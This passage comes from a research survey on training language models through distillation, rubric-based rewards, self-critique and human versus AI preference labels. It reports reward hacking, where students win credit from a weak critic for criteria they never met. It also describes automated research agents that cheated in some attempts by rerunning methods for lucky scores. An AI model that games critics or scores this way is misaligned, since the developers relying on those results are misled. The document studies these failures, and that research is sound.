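and the student learns to favour words with a high advantage, at each point in answers it wrote before this stage began. Suppose the teacher in the caffeine example gave "afternoon" 0.25, "evening" 0.70 and "morning" 0.05 before DPO, and has the probabilities in the first table now. The advantages are +0.69, −0.36 and −1.61. A student that copied the finished teacher would treat "afternoon" and "evening" as about equal, but ADPA pushes it towards "afternoon" because that is the direction in which DPO moved the teacher. As with pairs of weak answers, a direction doesn't show how far to go. ADPA therefore includes SFT on the chosen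 answers, and results got worse when the advantage had too much weight.

ADPA+ applies DCKD first and ADPA second. The table gives MT-Bench scores after training on about 7,000 preference pairs.

| Student | Before | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3, 0.5B | 2.54 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 3.29 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
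| Danube2, 1.8B | 3.80 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 4.26 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

GPT-4 scored the students' conversations, and ADPA+ beat DPO by 0.23 to 0.79 points on one preference dataset and by 0.24 to 0.61 on another. For the 1-billion-parameter student, plain SFT on the teacher's answers scored 3.74, above DCKD but below both versions of ADPA. ADPA+ raised that student's average on six tests of general ability from 42.0 to 43.0, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 6.8% to 5.2%. Nobody tested whether the students became safer.

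Gao and colleagues also turned the same advantages into ordinary reinforcement learning rewards, given either once per answer or once per word. In AlpacaEval comparisons with the ADPA student, the student rewarded per answer won 27.7% and the one rewarded per word won 40.0%, both below the 50% that would mean a tie. This order fits the idea that denser feedback helps, though part of ADPA's lead may come from the reinforcement learning algorithm being less stable.

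They also varied whose text the teachers scored. The win rate against standard ADPA, which uses the student's own text, was about 31% with the teacher's own answers or the dataset's chosen answers. The rejected answers worked almost as well as the student's text, with a win rate of 49.1%, perhaps because they had faults more like those of a small student.

The researchers trained the students of up to 1.8 billion parameters on four consumer graphics cards. They stored the teachers' 50 most probable words at each position beforehand, so no teacher had to run during training. They still had to train the teacher with DPO and run both the original and the DPO-trained teacher over every answer.

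### Safety

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested whether a student model can copy lasting safety from a teacher. Safety training often wears off after further training, even on harmless data. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, has poor general abilities but resists this loss because its developers rewrote unsafe documents in its pretraining data as safe explanations or refusals.

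The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same design. The researchers also trained every version on the same instruction and safety data, then measured the attack success rate before and after further training on school mathematics.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Average of four ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
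| Student, distilled on teacher's texts | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student, distilled on its own texts | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| Teacher, with the same safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

Before the mathematics training, all the students looked safe. Afterwards, only the one distilled on its own texts was still fairly safe. On-policy distillation didn't help when the teacher lacked the special pretraining, and attack success rose to 15.8%. The off-policy run used forward KL and the on-policy run used reverse KL, so the difference between them may not be due only to who wrote the texts.

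Copying the teacher made the student safer without reducing its general ability, so a teacher can be useful even if it is better than the student at only one thing. But when a fifth or more of the later training examples were harmful, the distilled student was no safer than the ordinary one, while the teacher remained much safer than both.

Even a teacher that refuses too much can work. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the student learned its safety without learning to refuse such requests. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), models learned from their own behaviour under a written safety policy. On the hardest set of jailbreaks, attack success fell by up to 25.0% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, 45.6% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 39.2% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. This resembles Constitutional AI, but the training target is the model's response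 to the policy instead of a critique and revision. Shang and colleagues point out that a student taught by a prompted copy of itself can't become safer than that copy.

Some of the benefit of on-policy training may not require probabilities. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, replaced safety answers from outside sources with checked answers from the student. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

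### What the teacher and student must share

A developer can run an open model and read all its probabilities, but can't use a service that returns only text for this kind of training. If the strongest available model is offered only through such a service, the developer has to choose between training on its written answers or judgements and training on the probabilities of a weaker open model.

The two models' vocabularies also have to match. One model may treat "caffeine" as a single unit while another splits it into "caff" and "eine", so their probabilities can't be compared directly. Shang and colleagues used GOLD, a method that groups units covering the same stretch of text and then matches the vocabulary entries both models share. With the same 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, GOLD reduced attack success after the mathematics training from 18.7% to 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama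 and from 16.7% to 11.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. A cruder method that paired units by position resulted in 23.6% attack success for the 3-billion-parameter student, worse than no distillation.

A student may also be too small to imitate its teacher. The table gives scores from *Qwen3 Technical Report*, measured with reasoning switched on. The first five models are distilled students and the last two are the teachers. In Arena-Hard, a language model judges answers to difficult user requests.

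| Parameters | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8.5 | 59.2 | 10.7 |
| 1.7B | 43.1 | 72.5 | 48.3 |
| 4B | 76.6 | 81.9 | 73.8 |
| 8B | 85.8 | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| 14B | 91.7 | 85.4 | 79.3 |
| 32B (teacher) | 93.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| 235B (teacher) | 95.6 | 83.4 | 85.7 |

An 8-billion-parameter student follows precise instructions as well as its teachers, but a student needs 14 billion parameters to come close in conversation. Students below 4 billion fall far behind on everything. The smaller students had also learned less in pretraining, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap is due to distillation. Larger students also came closer to their teachers in Gao and colleagues' results. On MT-Bench, ADPA+ closed about 7% of the distance to the teacher for the 0.5-billion-parameter student, 25% at 1 billion, 33% at 1.8 billion and 59% at 7 billion, although the students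 didn't all have the same teacher.

A bigger teacher isn't always better for a small student. Thinking Machines Lab planned to use Qwen3-32B as the teacher for its 8-billion-parameter student but got slightly better results with Qwen3-8B, though it still based its cost figures on the larger teacher. Reverse KL can make the right kind of answer more common only if the student already produces it occasionally, so both the lab and Qwen's developers began with SFT on a teacher's texts, just as small models need SFT before DPO.

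Finally, copying limits the student to the teacher's level. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, the KL divergence is zero and the student has nothing left to learn from the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by writing what the teacher would probably write. There is no separate reward model to exploit, but a student that closely matches the teacher also copies its faults. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes a variant meant to help students surpass the teacher and tests it on mathematics with students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

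## How do critique loops work in large models and on open-ended tasks?

The largest models have no stronger model to imitate, and many of their tasks have no reference answer. For these tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a critic mark each answer against it. Small models trained with rubrics score higher on medical and scientific questions. But they also learn to get credit from a weak critic for criteria they haven't met, and even with an accurate critic they can learn to write longer answers with more errors. Developers of large models describe similar loops but have published little evidence of how much the loops contribute.

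### Turning a rubric into a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric and use it for reinforcement learning:

1. A strong model reads the prompt and a reference answer, writes at least seven criteria, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The student writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. A critic marks each criterion as met or not met.
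4. A weighted sum turns the marks into a reward, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

The reward for an answer is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which count as met when the answer avoids them.

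One question in the medical data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows how two imaginary critics might mark an answer in which the student calculates 780 correctly but then recommends giving all of it.

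| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Says the values call for caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
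| Warns about correcting too quickly | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 5.3. The strict critic's reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and the lenient critic's is 2.4/5.3, or 0.45, because it gives full credit for the fourth criterion when the answer meets only half of it. Even the strict critic gives about a third of the full reward to an answer that recommends about five times the right dose. The instructions for writing these rubrics describe an answer that misses an essential criterion as invalid, but a weighted sum still gives that answer credit for the other criteria it meets.

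Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the critic read the whole rubric and give the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, which lets it mark an answer down heavily for a single dangerous mistake. This worked better overall than the weighted sum.

### Gains in medicine and science

The student was Qwen2.5-7B and the critic was GPT-4o-mini, with about 20,000 prompts in each of the two fields. The simplest baseline used the same critic without a rubric, again scoring from 1 to 10. Compared with this baseline, rubrics raised the student's score by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Writing a rubric for each prompt worked better than using the same four general criteria, such as being concise and correct, for every prompt.

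GPT-4o-mini also scored the HealthBench answers, so the student may have partly learned that model's preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence because that benchmark has an answer key.

Some of the improvement comes from the reference answers used to write the rubrics. In a separate experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained the student on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

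| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Critic's score, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Critic's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone helped about as much as a rubric alone, and using both helped most. A rubric is therefore most useful to a developer who also has good reference answers. The expert answers may have been good despite the low score for SFT, because HealthBench rewards answers that cover many points and an expert may have left some out.

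Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped critics of every size they tested, and the smaller ones most. Each critic compared about 3,000 clinician-approved answers with versions that another model had deliberately made worse. The researchers then trained a student with each of four critics. The table gives the students' scores on medical questions.

| Critic | With rubric | Without rubric |
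|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7B | 26.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, 14B | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 32B | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |

With a rubric, the 7-billion-parameter critic trained a better student than the 32-billion-parameter critic did without one. It also beat both larger Qwen critics when all three had rubrics, which suggests that differences of about a point are chance. The smallest critic's 4.7-point gain from the rubric is less likely to be chance. A rubric lists what to look for, so a small critic needs less medical knowledge of its own.

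Writing the rubrics doesn't necessarily take a large model either. Without reference answers, rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 32.7% using rubrics from the 72-billion-parameter version and 34.2% using rubrics from GPT-4o.

### Exploiting a weak critic

A rising reward can mean that the student's answers are improving, or that the student is producing more answers that the critic wrongly accepts. To tell which was happening, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel was not used in training.

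Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the critic had newly given the student credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members reject. For example, if the student newly gets credit for 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39, the rate is 39%.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen scored 21.4 out of 100 on HealthBench before training.

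| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 29.3 | 31.9 |
| Last HealthBench score | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak critic, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. By the end, most of the new credit in both fields was for criteria that, according to the panel, the student hadn't met. Larger students, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher marks from the panel, but their exploitation rates also rose by about 25 percentage points, as the smaller student's had.

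The critics made three kinds of mistakes, each accounting for roughly a third of 53,447 cases. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, as the lenient critic did in the bicarbonate example, gave credit for something the answer implied but never stated, or accepted a related but less precise claim. The stronger critic made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting multi-part criteria might prevent many mistakes of the first kind, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

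The stronger critic may have done better than its exploitation rate suggests, because the panel may sometimes be wrong when the two disagree. On answers that medical and science experts had marked, the critic scored 80 for agreement with the experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The panel members scored 79 to 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76.

The weak critic's reward kept rising, so it couldn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't need a panel. They had the student write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the student learns to answer as if it had the rubric. It stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's marks stopped rising, so a developer could stop training then.

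In the same test, the panel gave the untrained 7-billion-parameter student 0.75 out of 1 when its prompt included the medical rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. After training with the weak critic, the student never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Many criteria state the facts that a good answer should contain, so a student that can read them can easily meet them, but a user's question doesn't come with such a list.

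### Gaps in the rubric

A better critic can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical student model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. A panel of three models preferred the trained student on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality | Original | After rubric training |
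|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 characters to 5,778. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors and unwanted content. A student can therefore raise its reward by adding more claims, and it loses little if some of them are false. It is also easier to list what a good answer should include than to list every way it could go wrong.

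A stronger critic reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall score from one judge fell by 0.95 points with the strong critic and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong critic and 1.65 with the weak one. But when the judge had no rubric, the original model won more comparisons in all four runs.

The size of this reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions, which were to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it works against the kind of answer the student had learned to write. No people took part in the comparison. On HealthBench questions, where the physicians' rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the student's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

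The student's HealthBench score rose by about ten points during the same training that produced this small fall, so a higher HealthBench score doesn't guarantee a better answer overall. The same limitation applies to Gunjal and colleagues' medical gains.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and showed that it can look smaller when the evaluator is related to the critic. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluator, rubric training raised the student's coverage of required content by 5.5 points but lowered its score on physicians' criteria by 28.1 points. With an evaluator from the same family as the critic, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2.

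Adding negative criteria can help only if they describe faults that the student actually has. Gunjal and colleagues' student scored 37.2% on HealthBench with or without the negative criteria ("pitfalls") that a model had written. They suspect that the model couldn't predict which mistakes the student would make. Having the critic give one overall score may help more, because the score can reflect faults that no criterion covers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, overall scoring worked far better than standard rubric training for an 8-billion-parameter student (47.6 against 29.5).

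### Kimi K2's self-critique reward

These experiments used small and medium students. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, although it uses only 32 billion of them for any one word. *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, describes reinforcement learning on checkable tasks together with open-ended ones such as creative writing. On the open-ended tasks, K2 is its own critic:

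1. During SFT, K2 trains on preference data so that it can judge answers.
2. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each prompt, compares them in pairs using rubrics, and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
3. It also works on checkable tasks, and the results continually update the critic.

K2 uses three sets of criteria: general qualities its developers want, rules against tricks that could win undeserved reward, and criteria that people wrote for particular kinds of instruction. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the general qualities include clarity and conversational fluency, and the rules forbid answers that open with praise or justify themselves. K2's developers also set a maximum length for each type of task and penalise longer answers, which should limit the kind of growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

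The third step is meant to keep the critic accurate as the student changes. Suppose K2, acting as critic, prefers a polished solution to a mathematics problem, but the answer key shows that the solution is wrong. Training on that result can make the critic less likely to prefer an answer because it is polished. K2's developers expect the improvement to carry over to tasks without an answer key. That is plausible for a skill such as checking claims, but it is less clear why training on mathematics would help a critic choose between two poems.

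*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also used checkable results, in this case to choose the criteria. A student model writes rubrics for its own mathematical reasoning, and a separate model marks its attempts against them. A criterion counts only if the correlation between meeting it and getting the right answer is above 0.2. For example, if five of ten attempts are right, and four of the right ones and one of the wrong ones avoid tangents, the correlation is 0.6, so "avoids tangents" stays in the rubric. The student also gets a reward for proposing criteria that pass this test. A 7-billion-parameter student trained this way did better on three mathematics datasets than one rewarded only for right answers. This supports using an answer key to select criteria, but only for tasks that have one.

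*Kimi K2* gives no separate result for its self-critique reward. The finished model won 85.0% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the best of six rival models from mid-2025 won 72.8%. The self-critique reward may have contributed a lot to the model's result, but so may the pretraining or the SFT data.

### A loop that searches for training methods

A loop can also judge whole training methods instead of single answers. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an AI agent fine-tuned models to reduce sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, applied the idea to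 ten problems, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and made-up claims.

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a student model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the student on three to five tests, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts.

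The score for each test is the gain divided by the room for improvement, like Song and colleagues' relative gap, so a student that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over all the tests, which discourages methods that work on only one test. A method that closes 50% of the gap on one test and 18% on another scores 30%, while one that closes 80% and 0% scores 0%.

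The agents improved the students on all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The monitor rejected any method that trained on text from a stronger model, and 74% of the methods used the student's own outputs. For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the student on answers it had written without giving in to the user. Small models can therefore become safer by training on their own text, at least when a much stronger model designs the training.

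The gains probably came with some loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly harmed it, but their tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the researchers closed 20%.

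Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat. A fairer test compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both kinds did about equally well, which suggests that the agents didn't need people to choose the starting point, although people had still chosen the problems and the tests.

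An agent that can see its scores may also try to cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them, the agent ran the same method again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

Groups of 12 agents also ran the loop for a week each on two bigger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten problems together. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. Sonnet could change only the training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one used about 2,400 examples made from simple templates and public datasets. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

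That is a striking result for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising the audit score, so the result needs to be confirmed on a test that wasn't used in the search. The early version had also gone through some supervised training on alignment data, so the result doesn't come from the 2,400 examples alone.

### Unpublished training data

These reports on large models leave out how much of the training relied on people. K2 learned to judge from a mixture of open-source and in-house preference datasets, but *Kimi K2* doesn't give the amounts or how many of the labels came from people. People also wrote some of the rubrics and the starting prompts for safety training. Chen and colleagues compare their result with Anthropic's "full production alignment training" but don't break that training down into human and AI labels.

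Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can tell whether AI judgements replaced human labels in these models or added to them. K2's developers might have needed only a few thousand human preferences to start the critic, or several hundred thousand. The second would cost far more, and the published scores are consistent with either.

The reports show that a trillion-parameter model can be trained with its own rankings as a reward and perform well. They can't show how much the rankings helped, or whether a large model needs fewer human labels than a small one. To measure the effect of the rankings, a developer could train two copies of the model after SFT, one with the self-critique reward and one without it, and have people compare their answers.

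## Where are human labels still needed?

Companies rarely publish how many human labels they used to train their largest models, but researchers have directly compared human and AI labels on smaller ones. By 2023, models trained on AI labels were about as good at summarization and everyday conversation as models trained on ordinary human labels. Human labels still help when the labellers check facts, run code or have specialist knowledge, and they help most on the pairs of responses that an AI critic judges incorrectly.

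People also write the principles or rubrics that the critic applies, and they check whether its judgments are sound. Both tasks take far less labour than labelling every pair, but the experiments that replaced human labels still depended on them.

### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of a student model at Google, using the same pairs of answers. People labelled the pairs for one version, and a critic model labelled them for the other. The student was the extra-small model in the 2023 PaLM 2 family, and the critic was the large one. The paper doesn't give their parameter counts.

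The critic compared each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and gave the probability that each answer was better. A reward model trained on the average of the two results then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The data included 92,000 pairs of forum-post summaries and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and harmless conversation. The table shows how often human raters preferred the first student in each row.

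| Comparison | Summarising | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT only | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT only | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels is statistically significant. The students trained on AI labels and on human labels both wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, which may have swayed the raters. Correcting for length lowered the win rates on summaries to 59% for AI labels and 61% for human labels, but did not change the gap between them.

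AI labels did better than human labels on harmlessness. Raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the student trained on AI labels, compared with 76% from the student trained on human labels and 64% after SFT alone. But the raters judged only harmlessness on this task, so a student could have scored well by refusing more often.

On every task, the reward models trained on human labels predicted new human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels. For helpful conversation, their accuracy was 76.0%, against 67.8%. The language models trained with the two kinds of reward model were still equally good, so a reward model's accuracy on such a test doesn't reliably predict how useful it is for training. For summaries, combining both kinds of label was no better than using human labels alone.

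In the AI-labelled version, the AI replaced people only in labelling the training pairs. Lee and colleagues still used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task to test different instructions for the critic and choose the best. For summaries, the best instructions resembled the rating guidelines that human labellers get. The final evaluation used about 18,000 human ratings.

### Critic size and agreement with people

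Lee and colleagues also measured how often critics of three sizes agreed with human labels on summaries. The last column shows how often a critic chose the same position, first or second, after the two summaries swapped places.

| Critic | Agreement with people | Same position chosen after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% |

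In more than half of the pairs, the smallest critic's choice depended on the order of the summaries, which helps explain its low agreement with people. The large critic seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with one another, which is 73% to 77% of the time on this dataset. However, Lee and colleagues tested the critics only on pairs where the human labeller was confident, which are easier to judge.

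A critic can be wrong fairly often and still be useful. Raters preferred an extra-small student model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time when the critic was also extra-small, and 71% of the time when the critic was large. After correcting for length, both figures were 59%. If the extra-small critic's errors are partly random, the random ones cancel out over thousands of pairs.

The extra-small model did even better when it scored the student's answers from 1 to 10 directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the SFT model's 74% of the time. In helpful conversation, where the critic and the student started as the same model, the student won 66% of comparisons with its earlier version. A small model can therefore improve its conversation by using its own judgement, although small models could rarely correct their own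 mathematics in earlier experiments.

A small trained critic can predict people's preferences as well as a much more capable general model, but it needs good preference data to learn from. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained reward models on 26 million preference pairs that they selected with help from people and AI models. On a test of real human preferences, the versions based on Qwen3 were right 65.3% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters, 67.6% at 1.7 billion, 69.5% at 4 billion and 70.6% at 8 billion. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 67.7%.

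### Human labels with and without tools

Liu and colleagues studied what makes preference data good by starting from one reward model and adding pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by AI models alone raised its average score on reward-model tests by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. When the AI labellers saw similar pairs that people had already labelled, the score was 0.9 points higher than with unguided AI labels.

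These results seem to contradict those of Lee and colleagues, but the human labellers worked in different ways. Liu and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

- With only the conversation and the two answers, the labels raised the score by 0.4 points.
- With a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, they raised it by 1.1 points.
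- With the full procedure, they raised it by 3.2 points. Labellers had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, and they could consult other AI models.

Before this experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. People who only read two answers and pick one may therefore add little more than an AI critic. Most of the gain came from checking the answers. The AI labellers did not have the same tools as the people, so it is unclear how much of the advantage requires a person.

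Besides training on the human-labelled pairs, the researchers used them to find which kinds of pairs the current reward model got wrong, then looked for similar pairs for the AI models to label. The human-labelled pairs also served as examples for those AI models and as a test for choosing the best version of the reward model. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the system processed tens of millions more without further human labelling.

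### Specialist labels in HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labellers throughout *HelpSteer3-Preference* and banned them from using language models. The dataset has 40,476 pairs covering general requests, science and engineering, code, and languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and three to five of them judged each pair. Science labellers needed a relevant degree, and code labellers needed software engineering experience.

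Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as a reward model on several datasets. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model scores the better answer higher even when the worse one is longer or has more formatting. JudgeBench tests whether it scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

| Training data | Labelled by | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, English parts | People | 79.9 | 73.7 |
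| HelpSteer3, other languages | People | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, all parts | People | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| INF-ORM-Preference | People and AI | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | People and AI | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The human-labelled datasets did best, but they also contain different prompts and answers, so the labels may not be the cause. The full HelpSteer3 dataset leads the better mixed dataset by only about two points on each test. For a clean comparison, an AI critic would have to relabel the HelpSteer3 pairs.

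Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a medium model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The English reward model raised its Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, while an older reward model, also trained on human labels, raised it to 80.7. Good human labels can therefore still improve a capable medium model. However, the experiment did not test a reward model trained on AI labels, and Arena-Hard uses an AI evaluator.

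Human labels are a poor way to teach a model to judge whether code is correct. The reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's code pairs scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where guessing would score 50%. HelpSteer3's labellers were instructed to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench measures only correctness. Running tests can give better labels for correctness, but human judgements are useful for teaching a model to write readable code.

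### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

A developer can combine the two kinds of label by having an AI critic label everything and people correct its likely errors. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find those errors:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The reward model scores both answers in each pair. A large gap in favour of GPT-4o's choice means that the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative gap means that it may be wrong.
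3. People label a batch of the doubtful pairs. If a gap is very strongly negative, the system reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern best. Then the process returns to the second step.
5. The last reward model labels the whole dataset.

The method therefore chooses pairs by how badly their labels fit the pattern, not by topic. Xu and colleagues tested it on 161,000 pairs of helpful and harmless conversations and 93,000 pairs of summaries, from the same sources Lee and colleagues used. With human labels for 6% of the conversation pairs, the reward model agreed with people 89.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summary pairs, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

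They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives each trained student's win rate against the same model after SFT only, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels | Conversation | Summarising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
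| Human labels as first collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels after cleaning by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The original human labels were hardly better than GPT-4o's. Cleaning the human labels made a bigger difference, at least for conversation. Xu and colleagues used a reward model trained on all the human labels to find those that didn't fit the pattern, then reversed them. This changed 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels.

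The experiment also used the same cleaned labels in place of human labellers, so nobody labelled any new pairs. A reward model had already made these labels more consistent, which probably made it easier for another reward model to predict the rest from a small sample than it would be with real labellers. A developer would therefore probably need people to label more than 6% or 7% of the pairs.

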